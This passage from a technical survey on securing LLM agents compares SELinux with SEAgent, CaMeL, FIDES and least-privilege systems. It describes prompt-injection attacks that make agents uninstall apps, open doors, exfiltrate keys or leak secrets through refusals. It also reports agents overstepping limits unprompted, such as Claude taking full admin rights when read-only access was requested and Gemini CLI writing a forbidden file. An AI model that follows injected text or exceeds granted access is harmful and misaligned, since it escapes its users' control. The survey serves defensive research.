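Policies of this kind get long. Loscocco and Smalley list six rules that let an administrator run `insmod`, a small program that adds code to the kernel. The rules cover running the program, changing domain, entering the new domain through this program, using files that are already open, using the special privilege, and signalling when the program ends. They acknowledge that such a policy could be difficult to write and to check against its goals, and that SELinux would need ready-made policies before people without security expertise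 could use it.

Linux distributions now supply those policies, but administrators still make mistakes, often with labels. Red Hat's *Top Three Causes of Problems* gives the example of a website kept in `/srv/myweb` instead of the standard folder. Its files inherit the general type `var_t`, so SELinux stops Apache from reading them. The correct fix is to give the folder the type for web content. An administrator might instead use `audit2allow`, which turns logged denials into rules permitting the same actions, but this could let Apache read every `var_t` file anywhere on the system. Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* warns against using the tool as a first response and recommends checking the labels first.

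Administrators can also switch to permissive mode, in which SELinux logs violations but blocks nothing. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* advises against this on working systems, although it is useful for developing a policy. Software vendors sometimes suggest it for troubleshooting, and MariaDB includes instructions for temporarily putting its database server in permissive mode. Administrators may then forget to turn enforcement back on, because everything works without it.

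The largest concession is that Red Hat's default policy confines services such as Apache but leaves ordinary users' processes unconfined, with rules that allow them almost everything. When Ančincová and colleagues ran Apache unconfined and repeated the request for the mislabelled file, the request succeeded. Red Hat's stricter policy for military-style security levels was unusable on desktop machines because it did not support their graphical display.

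If Ana starts a coding agent on such a machine, the agent also runs unconfined unless somebody writes a policy for it, even with SELinux in enforcing mode. SELinux has worked best for programs with a fixed set of tasks. Its maintainers largely gave up on confining what users do interactively, and a general-purpose agent does much the same range of things as a user.

### How SEAgent labels tools and traces paths

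Christodorescu and colleagues point out that SELinux can rely on a clear interface between processes and the kernel, whereas agents go straight from a prompt to tool calls with no layers in between. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to supply such a layer with SEAgent, which applies SELinux-style policies to tool calls and messages between agents.

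They begin with a strict definition of privilege escalation. Let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action *a* such that

*a* ∉ *T*(*q*).

If Ana asks an agent to correct the references in her thesis, her request covers editing the thesis but not emailing it to a stranger. Nobody can list in advance the actions that every possible request covers, so SEAgent instead looks for paths by which hostile text could have led to a sensitive action.

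To do this, it needs a label on every component. The databases in this table are document collections from which an agent retrieves passages relevant to its task.

| Attribute | Applies to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the operation | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Kind of action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy of the output | Tools, databases | General, personal |
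| Integrity | Tools, databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Execute" includes actions such as sending a message or making a payment. "Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the content or agent, so it may be malicious.

Suppose a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, and a stranger has written in it that the settings agent should uninstall the Slack app. SEAgent proceeds as follows:

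1. It starts a graph with one node for the user, one for the messaging agent and an arrow between them.
2. The messaging agent reads the text. SEAgent adds a node for the reading tool and an arrow from the tool back to the agent, because information has flowed that way.
3. The messaging agent passes the stranger's instruction to the settings agent, and SEAgent adds another arrow.
4. The settings agent calls the uninstalling tool. Before the tool runs, SEAgent adds it to the graph and compares the paths in the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific.
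5. The first policy that matches determines whether SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

When SEAgent prompts the user for a decision, it shows the path that led to the call. The user can refuse the call, allow it once, or always allow that pattern.

At the end of each request, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted by the search could remain in the agent's context with no record of its origin. SEAgent saves past messages and tool results in a permanent record. For each new request, a separate model selects the relevant entries by number, so it may choose the wrong entries but cannot write new ones. SEAgent then restores the selected entries together with their sources.

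### A SEAgent policy beside the SELinux rule

This is SEAgent's main policy against prompt injection, with the variables renamed for clarity:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$Source -> * -> tool:$Target
Rule Source.object=="EXTERNAL"
     AND Source.integrity=="UNFILTERED"
     AND (Target.action=="WRITE" OR Target.action=="EXECUTE")
     AND (Target.sensitivity=="HIGH" OR Target.sensitivity=="MODERATE")
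```

The rule blocks a tool that changes something important if unverified text from outside could have reached the agent calling it. The star stands for whatever lies between the two tools. Ji and colleagues intend the star to cover indirect routes, but their published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. Read literally, the algorithm would miss the Slack attack, in which the instruction passed through two agents.

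| | SELinux rule for Apache | SEAgent policy against injection |
|---|---|---|
| What it matches | One process acting on one file | A path from one tool to another |
| Effect | Allows an action | Blocks an action |
| If nothing matches | The kernel refuses | The call goes ahead |
| What the label does | Limits what the process can do | Describes what the tool is supposed to do |

The third row reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A missing SEAgent policy goes unnoticed until an attacker exploits the gap, whereas a missing SELinux rule causes a noticeable failure.

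SEAgent is also less mandatory than its description as "mandatory access control" suggests, because when a user chooses "always allow", it writes a permanent exception that takes precedence over the more general policies. An operator who wanted strictly mandatory control would have to remove that option.

### What the benchmarks measured

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. In IsolateGPT, a model in a central hub plans the task, and each tool has a separate "spoke" run by its own model. If a spoke tries to use a tool outside the plan, IsolateGPT treats it as a possible attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in two test suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

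| Test | Undefended agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: making the agent misuse a tool | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: instructions hidden in a database | 50–80% | 43–55% through the hub, 3–6% through a spoke | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

IsolateGPT did not protect its hub from the documents the hub read. The spokes were safer, but for plans with several steps it created an anonymous spoke without proper permission checks. In a simulated smart home, a poisoned document made such a spoke open the front door.

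SEAgent's zeros differ from a model's low failure rate because SEAgent decides by comparing labels, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the injection and trying again. But the result also follows closely from the test's design, since these attacks lead from unverified text to a sensitive tool or from private data to an email, and the policies forbid those paths. For attacks by untrusted agents, Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark and relied on case studies. In one, a search agent from an outside developer had hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the door, and SEAgent blocked the request.

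The paper measures usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. On tasks that needed two tools, the undefended agent made 79% of the calls correctly, SEAgent 71% and IsolateGPT 37%. The paper describes IsolateGPT's loss as up to 34%, but that figure is its gap from SEAgent in percentage points. IsolateGPT scored 42 points below the undefended agent. It also wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. SEAgent made no such errors on these tasks and only two in the whole test.

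The memory component was off in that comparison. With it on, in the benchmark's original format, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50%, against 74% for the undefended agent. The paper calls the overall difference modest, since average accuracy across all tasks was 68%, against 73% for the undefended agent. In another test, with several cooperating agents, SEAgent raised the goal completion rate by up to 10.7 points. However, a model simulated the tools in that test, and the researchers assigned no labels and enforced no policies, so the result doesn't show how access control affects performance.

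The injection policy could block many ordinary tasks because they follow the same path as an attack. In the labels for AgentDojo, the tool that reads email is external and unfiltered, and the tool that sends email is an "execute" tool of moderate sensitivity. The policy therefore forbids an agent to read a message and then answer it. Ji and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but not how many of its legitimate tasks the agent could finish under SEAgent.

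Both false alarms on API-Bank were of this kind. The agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. This would prevent the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let a stranger's edit influence a health record.

### If the tools are not trustworthy

One of Ji and colleagues' stated assumptions is that the tools come from a trusted supplier. If Ana installs a citation checker labeled "read, low sensitivity" that secretly uploads her files, SEAgent records only one harmless call. It has no node or arrow for the upload, because the upload happens inside the tool.

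SEAgent assumes that a tool behaves as its label describes, but nothing makes the tool do so. SELinux does not need this assumption about the programs it confines, because the kernel uses Apache's label to limit what Apache can do, even if its code is malicious. I think the lack of this enforcement is the most serious loss in the move from SELinux to SEAgent, because mandatory access control exists largely to contain programs that misbehave.

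*ToolGuardian* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that a tool from an outside developer may abuse the authority an agent gives it. It applies fixed logical rules to decide whether to admit the tool, and later to authorise each call in the context of the task. Vetting can catch a tool whose behaviour contradicts its description, but it may not catch everything, so a tool that handles anything valuable still needs a kernel-enforced sandbox.

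### If the agent exceeds its task by itself

SEAgent's other main assumption is that an agent exceeds its privileges only when an adversary prompts it. Two incidents already described contradict this, because neither involved an attacker. Claude chose a role with full administrative control when an employee had asked for read-only access, and Gemini CLI's model used the shell to write a forbidden file.

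By the paper's definition, these are privilege escalations because the task did not require them. But SEAgent's injection policies match paths that contain unverified text. If Ana asks for a tidier folder and the agent deletes her old drafts, the path runs from Ana to the agent to the deletion tool. It contains no unverified text, so no policy matches and SEAgent allows the deletion.

An operator could use the policy language to set a safer default by adding a rule that prompts the user before any highly sensitive call, whatever led to it. However, reading email and calendar events are both labelled highly sensitive in InjecAgent, so Ana would be prompted often and would probably start choosing "always allow". SELinux can refuse by default because somebody worked out in advance what Apache needs. Doing the same for an agent requires a policy for each task.

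### Who assigns the labels

Ideally, each tool's developer or provider would label it, because they know how it works. They also have an interest in labels that cause no interruptions. For the tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Ji and colleagues checked this method on InjecAgent's 80 tools using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means two labellers agree completely. Kappa was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, which appears in all four policies they tested.

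The model rated a tool that opens web addresses as low in sensitivity, while the human labellers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Under the model's rating, none of the four policies would ever block the tool.

The labels are also fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) that static rules cannot cope with the changing flows of information between agents. They want access decisions to depend on relationships and circumstances, and to allow partial answers, such as a summary or a redacted document. Ji and colleagues accept that labels which change at run time would be more precise, but defend fixed ones because people can predict and audit the resulting decisions. Their defence is good where security matters most, because a model that judged the circumstances or wrote the summary would become part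 of the trusted computing base.

### One label for a shell

A fixed label suits a tool that does one thing, but InjecAgent includes a shell, which can do almost anything. The human labellers classified the shell as local, execute, highly sensitive, unfiltered and general. These labels make SEAgent both too strict and too lax when applied to a coding agent.

The injection policy is too strict after the agent has used a web-browsing tool. The shell is highly sensitive, so the policy blocks every later shell command in that request, including one that only runs the project's tests.

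The policy is too lax if the agent downloads the same page with a shell command. It applies only to text from external tools, and the shell counts as local, so the agent may then run any command on the page. A second policy forbids emailing the output of tools that return personal data, but the shell's output counts as general. An agent could therefore print Ana's private key with a shell command and email it to a stranger, and none of the four policies would match. The labelling model had labelled the shell's output "personal", but the human labellers changed it to "general".

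Labeling the shell as external would not solve the problem, because the output of its first command would block the second, and the agent could run only one command per request. SEAgent's policies can also test a call's arguments against text patterns. That works for an email address but, as with other checks on tool calls, not for a command that runs a script. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that SEAgent and similar systems can enforce a relationship between calls only when the monitor observes it.

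SELinux handles shells better than SEAgent does because it can give the programs a shell starts their own labels. When a user's shell starts the password program, the kernel uses that program's type to move the process into a new domain. SEAgent represents a shell call as a single node in its graph, whatever programs the call starts.

### Mandatory limits below the tool call

For this reason, several systems from 2026 put the mandatory limits on processes. *ClawLess* (2026) translates a policy into rules about system calls and enforces them with a user-space kernel, a program that handles the agent's system calls in place of the real kernel. Any script the agent runs goes into a further sandbox with only a subset of the agent's permissions, so nobody has to label the script or predict what it does. The translation needs care because Linux often has two system calls for nearly the same operation,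 and rules that cover only one leave the other open.

*Sandlock* (2026) uses the kernel's Landlock module to enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a program may write to. A separate supervisor makes decisions that depend on current conditions, such as how many processes are running. If the kernel is too old to enforce the full policy, Sandlock does not start, whereas many programs would continue with weaker protection. This avoids the main danger of permissive mode, which is that a system can appear protected when it isn't.

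These systems confine an agent's commands regardless of why the model issued them, so they also work against an overeager agent. But unlike SEAgent, they don't record what led to each action.

*ContractWarden* tries to recover some of that history inside the kernel. Seccomp, Landlock and AppArmor, another Linux module for confining programs, can restrict access to a file or a network, but they cannot easily express a rule such as "once a process has read this file, it may not send data out, and neither may anything that receives the data from it". ContractWarden attaches this state to the kernel's records of processes and files, so the restriction can follow the data when one program saves it in a new file and another opens that file. A person authorises the limits beforehand, and the agent cannot extend them.

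## Tracking where data came from with information-flow control

ContractWarden's restriction follows data from file to file, whereas ordinary access control decides only who may open each file. The difference matters when every step is legitimate on its own. Suppose Ana lets her agent read her supervisor's confidential comments on her thesis and send email. Both permissions are sensible, but the agent must not email the comments to Ben. The access matrix has one cell for reading the comments and another for sending email, but nothing links the two. SELinux's type enforcement has the same gap whenever one domain holds both permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls access control a gate because it only allows or denies requests for access. Information-flow control also covers what happens after access is granted, by labeling data by source or secrecy and restricting where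 the data, and anything derived from it, may go.

### Secrecy, integrity and Denning's lattice

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to stop the program from leaking it to its owner. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, it could hide a few facts in the bill it issues, or signal them by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson called signaling through slowdowns a covert channel, because the machine's speed was not designed to carry information. He added that a confined program must not call an unconfined, untrusted program, because that program could leak the data.

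In the same year David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a US research organisation, published a model of military secrecy levels with two main rules:

- No reading up: a subject may read only objects at or below its own level.
- No writing down: a subject may write only to objects at or above its own level.

The second rule addresses confinement. A program with clearance for secret files cannot copy one into a public file, even if its user wants it to.

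Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity, which is how far people can rely on data. A subject may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself. Applied strictly, these rules would forbid an agent allowed to edit Ana's thesis from reading the web at all. Biba also described a milder version where a subject that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data. Information-flow control for agents mostly follows this version. An agent that has read a stranger's web page may continue working, but it loses the right to take important actions.

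Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplies a general rule for combining labels. The labels have an order, in which ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data may flow from the first label to the second. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*).

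Suppose Ana's agent summarises her supervisor's comments together with a public web page on citation style. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read a piece of data and who may have written it. The summary's label would be the join of the two inputs' labels, which keeps only the readers that both inputs allow and includes all the possible writers of either.

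| Data | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's comments | Ana, supervisor | Supervisor |
| Web page | Everyone | Anyone |
| Summary of both | Ana, supervisor | Anyone |

A secrecy rule stops the agent from emailing Ben the summary because he isn't permitted to read it. Because anyone may have written part of the summary, an integrity rule also stops the agent from following advice in it to delete a chapter.

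### Why a model collects every label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each calculation. If a line adds a price and a tax without reading the customer's notes, the total does not need the notes' label. In a language model, every passage in the input may influence every word of the output, and nobody can reliably show which passages did. It is safest to assume that the output depends on all of them and give it the join of all their labels.

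The agent loop makes this worse because the harness keeps adding tool results to the same input. If Ana's agent reads one web page, everything it writes for the rest of the session counts as possibly written by a stranger. If it also reads the supervisor's comments, everything it writes after that counts as confidential too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

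Costa and colleagues measured the drop in task completion on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated tasks that Ji and colleagues also used. They added labels and policy checks to a basic agent running GPT-4o and changed nothing else. With no attacker present, the share of tasks the agent completed in Slack, a workplace messaging service, fell from 93% to 20%.

Costa and colleagues describe a remedy that estimates which earlier messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model generated it without seeing the other messages. The best-known designs instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

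### How CaMeL carries out a request

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. The privileged model can use tools and never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how. Suppose Ana writes, "Find Ben's address in my latest email and remind him that we meet tomorrow."

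1. The privileged model receives Ana's request, but not the email. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Ben's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, body="We meet tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the email under the name `message`, with labels that record its source and its permitted readers.
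3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It cannot call a tool or send any text to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter computed `address` from `message`, so it gives the address the same labels.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, a short function that inspects the arguments and their labels. This address came from untrusted text, so the policy may refuse the call or ask Ana to confirm it.

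CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they describe data and are not the unforgeable tokens that grant access to an object.

Separating the models protects the plan. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the privileged model never reads it, and the program contains no line that forwards anything. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch. Willison's original design also protected the plan, but not the values inside it, so a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's. The labels and policies in steps 4 and 5 are meant to catch this.

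When an agent's plan is a complete program, it can also be checked before any tool runs, which an ordinary agent loop does not allow. In Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues' *CaMeLoT* (2026), an automatic checker does this by examining every path through the program. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan never requests it. CaMeL might analyse an alert at length and detect the omission only at the last step. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and returns the offending path so that the model can repair the plan. Because the checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

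### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran an adapted copy of CaMeL on all of them. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the harmless tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw, which keeps the ordinary agent loop. *Kairos* (2026), which also proposes a rival defence, found that a GPT-4.1 agent with CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on three of the settings and found that task completion dropped from about 77% with no defence to about 53% with CaMeL.

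Although two of these three teams were promoting their own defence and had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, all three found a large loss. The spread from 30% to 53% suggests that the results depend heavily on the model and the adaptation.

Part of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

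The rest comes from fixing the plan in advance. If Ana asks the agent to do whatever her supervisor's latest email requests, nobody can write the program before reading the email. The restriction is deliberate. A 2025 paper, which Willison quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends several designs of this kind because they prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

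### How FIDES chooses one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES, proposed by Costa and colleagues, keeps the agent loop and hides data only when it has to. Suppose Ana asks her agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to her calendar.

1. The main model calls the email tool. The harness compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the conversation so far. It stores the untrusted fields in variables and gives the model only their names. Trusted fields stay visible.
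2. The main model asks an isolated model whether the hidden text contains a meeting request, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
3. The main model opens the answer. The answer derives from untrusted text, but a policy may accept it because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the main model does not open.
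5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable. The harness checks the policy and fills in the contents.

The main model may also read a variable's full contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the harness blocks any later call that needs a trusted context.

FIDES has two basic policies. An important action may proceed only if the decision to take it depended solely on trusted data, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A designer can require either or both policies for a given tool. The table shows results for GPT-4o with no attacker present, except in the column that counts successful attacks.

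| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with labels alone 42%, and FIDES 50%. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost with labels alone. In travel, hiding data lowered the completion rate, because the policies already let most travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score in travel from 41% to 68%.

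The zeros should be interpreted with caution. They exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful against FIDES, because Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that they were not real successes. They also marked a field as untrusted only if some attack in AgentDojo used that kind of field, so their labels matched where the attacks would appear, which a real-world operator would not know in advance. The test also left out the yes-or-no answers of step 2, so it doesn't show how well they work.

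Without policy enforcement, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing stopped the main model from opening a malicious variable and continuing its task.

### Approving data instead of actions

Information-flow control interferes most with tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a prompt injection takes the same form. If a landlord's bill and a thief's forgery both arrive as untrusted files, they carry the same label, so the system can't use labels to distinguish them.

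Somebody therefore has to make exceptions, through endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted, or declassification, which releases selected secrets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES with built-in endorsement. Its agent takes the policies into account when it plans. To act on an email that contains ten small jobs, for example, it can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of asking for approval ten times.

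Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier tests measured the loss of usefulness from securing an agent. Those tests allowed the secured agent no human help, but let the undefended agent take important actions that a careful product would have sent to a person for approval. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri's team instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without needing approval.

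| Agent | Completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels save people work. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The comparison assumes that people approve only what they should, which the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode study mostly failed to do. Fewer questions may help people pay attention, but a mistaken endorsement does more harm than a mistaken approval because it lets through every instruction in the email.

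*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the split between models in another way. A secondary model that has read untrusted data may still call tools, but its labels limit which calls go through.

### False data inside a sound plan

A value can have the right type and still be false. A malicious email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary or the wrong meeting time, and the agent will continue the plan using that value. Policies can require trusted values for the most important arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, but requiring them everywhere would prevent the agent from using anything it read.

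The danger grows when the plan has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model gets no input from the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the split.

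A typical plan includes a branch that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen detected a notice, the plan's branch ran, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. This attack, which they call branch steering, worked without any instruction reaching the privileged model. Policies help little because a click has no fixed meaning, so they tested cross-checks between the screenshot, the page's code and a second model. Those checks are probabilistic, and the researchers designed attacks to exploit the weaknesses of each.

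Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, with no extra policies. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The database contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator never obeyed it, but copied a summary containing it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a line of code that sent the email.

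Their repair sends the trusted request and the untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. The last two figures are close, but an attacker who knows about the gap could use the demonstrated method to exploit it. The gap is also a modern case of Lampson's warning about a confined program that calls an unconfined one.

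### Leaks through choices and refusals

Information can escape without anyone copying it. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw in CaMeL that researchers have known in other systems for decades. In a simplified example, a program sets `rich` to true, changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if `rich` is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. The privileged model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, so an outsider could not normally insert this code, but the model might write something similar by accident.

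FIDES's guarantee covers only data that the agent passes along directly. FIDES does not try to stop implicit flows, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because stopping implicit flows would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

Garby and colleagues' own design, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every operation updates the labels. Their computer-checked proof shows that secrets cannot affect what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. In the banking tests, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. As with seL4, the guarantee depends on people setting the system up correctly, which here means choosing the right labels and policies.

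Whether a program finishes can leak information about secret data. When a policy blocks a CaMeL program, an outer loop that the labels do not cover tries again. Each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, depending on whether the policy blocks it, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) shows how an injected instruction could use refusals to leak information from any agent that calls tools. For example, a web page contains an instruction to open a protected password file. The monitor refuses with the message "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The page's next instruction is to email that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from any tool result, so label tracking does not stop it. By testing many file names, an attacker could map what a machine holds and how its owner protects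 it.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor keeps a graph of tool calls and the data that passed between them. It also records each refusal in the graph, links the refusal to the next call, and blocks that call. It stopped the attacks in all three test scenarios, while a simpler tracker stopped none. This is weak evidence, because Chinaei built each scenario around one feature that the simpler tracker lacks.

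The monitor cannot detect whether a refusal influenced the next call, so it also blocks harmless calls. As written, the algorithm seems to record that block as a new refusal, in which case one denied file could stop every later call in the session. A simpler precaution is to return the same message for a forbidden file and a missing one. But ActPlane and Claude Code's auto mode explain their refusals so that the agent can correct itself, and more detailed explanations can leak more information.

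## Least privilege when the task is set in plain language

Information-flow control limits what an agent may do with data it has read, whereas least privilege withholds any right the task does not need. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a secret by email, whatever it has read. The difficulty is working out which rights a task needs.

### Listing a program's needs in advance

On an ordinary system, administrators apply least privilege by considering what a program is for. A web server has to read its pages and accept connections, so the administrator creates a service account, a user identity for a program instead of a person, and gives it access to the web folder and little else. Because the server does the same work every day, these permissions stay valid until the program changes.

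Android applies the same idea to phone apps. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an app generally has a single purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs from a list that Android provides. An analyst can also read the app's code to check whether a torch app, for instance, needs to read the user's contacts.

An agent has no such fixed purpose, so companies tend to grant it all the access it might need. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent in a business typically holds every credential its role could require, whatever task it is doing. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) similarly criticizes coding agents for inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access on installation, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that the default should be no access.

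### Excess privilege and the minimal set

Excess privilege is the rights granted minus the rights needed. If *G* is the set of actions that the system permits and *T*(*q*) is the smallest set that fulfils the request *q*, then

excess(*q*) = *G* \ *T*(*q*),

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The opposite error is *T*(*q*) \ *G*, the actions that the task needs but the system forbids. If that set is not empty, the task fails.

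Suppose an agent has full access to its user's GitLab session. The user asks it to comment on issue 745 and later to summarize the same issue.

| Action | To post the comment | To summarise the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Needed | Needed |
| Write in its comment box | Needed | Excess |
| Open another issue that 745 depends on | Excess | Perhaps needed |
| Open the project's settings | Excess | Excess |

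Nobody knows which column applies until the user states the task. Even then, the third row depends on what issue 745 contains, which the agent learns only by reading it.

Ji and colleagues count any action outside *T*(*q*) as privilege escalation. They call this minimal set "oracle-defined", meaning it assumes an all-knowing judge that no real system has. The definition still shows why excess privilege matters. A perfect monitor allows only actions in *G*, so every escalation that succeeds must be in *G* \ *T*(*q*). If that set were empty, even an agent under an attacker's complete control could not escalate, provided that each "action" includes details such as the recipient and the text.

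Experiments can approximate the oracle when a task is repeatable. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the permissions that a software project's instructions request for coding agents. Its system removes one permission, runs the task again in a restricted sandbox, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes the project's tests. This method requires tests, which most plain-language requests lack. It can also mislead when either of two permissions would be enough, because the task succeeds with either one removed but fails with both removed.

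A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in the permissions that online services publish. For example, an agent might find out when Ana is free by reading either her calendar or her email. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is less intrusive.

Agents left to choose their own tools often pick ones with more privilege than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that also found substantial over-privilege among ten newer leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Limits on privilege therefore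 have to come from outside the agent's own choice of tools.

### Progent's changing rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express the limit as rules about tools and their arguments. Ordinary code checks every tool call and blocks any call that no rule allows. People can write the rules, but a language model usually does so, because each request needs different ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

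1. The policy model reads the request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email, by its sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes permission to read recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages.
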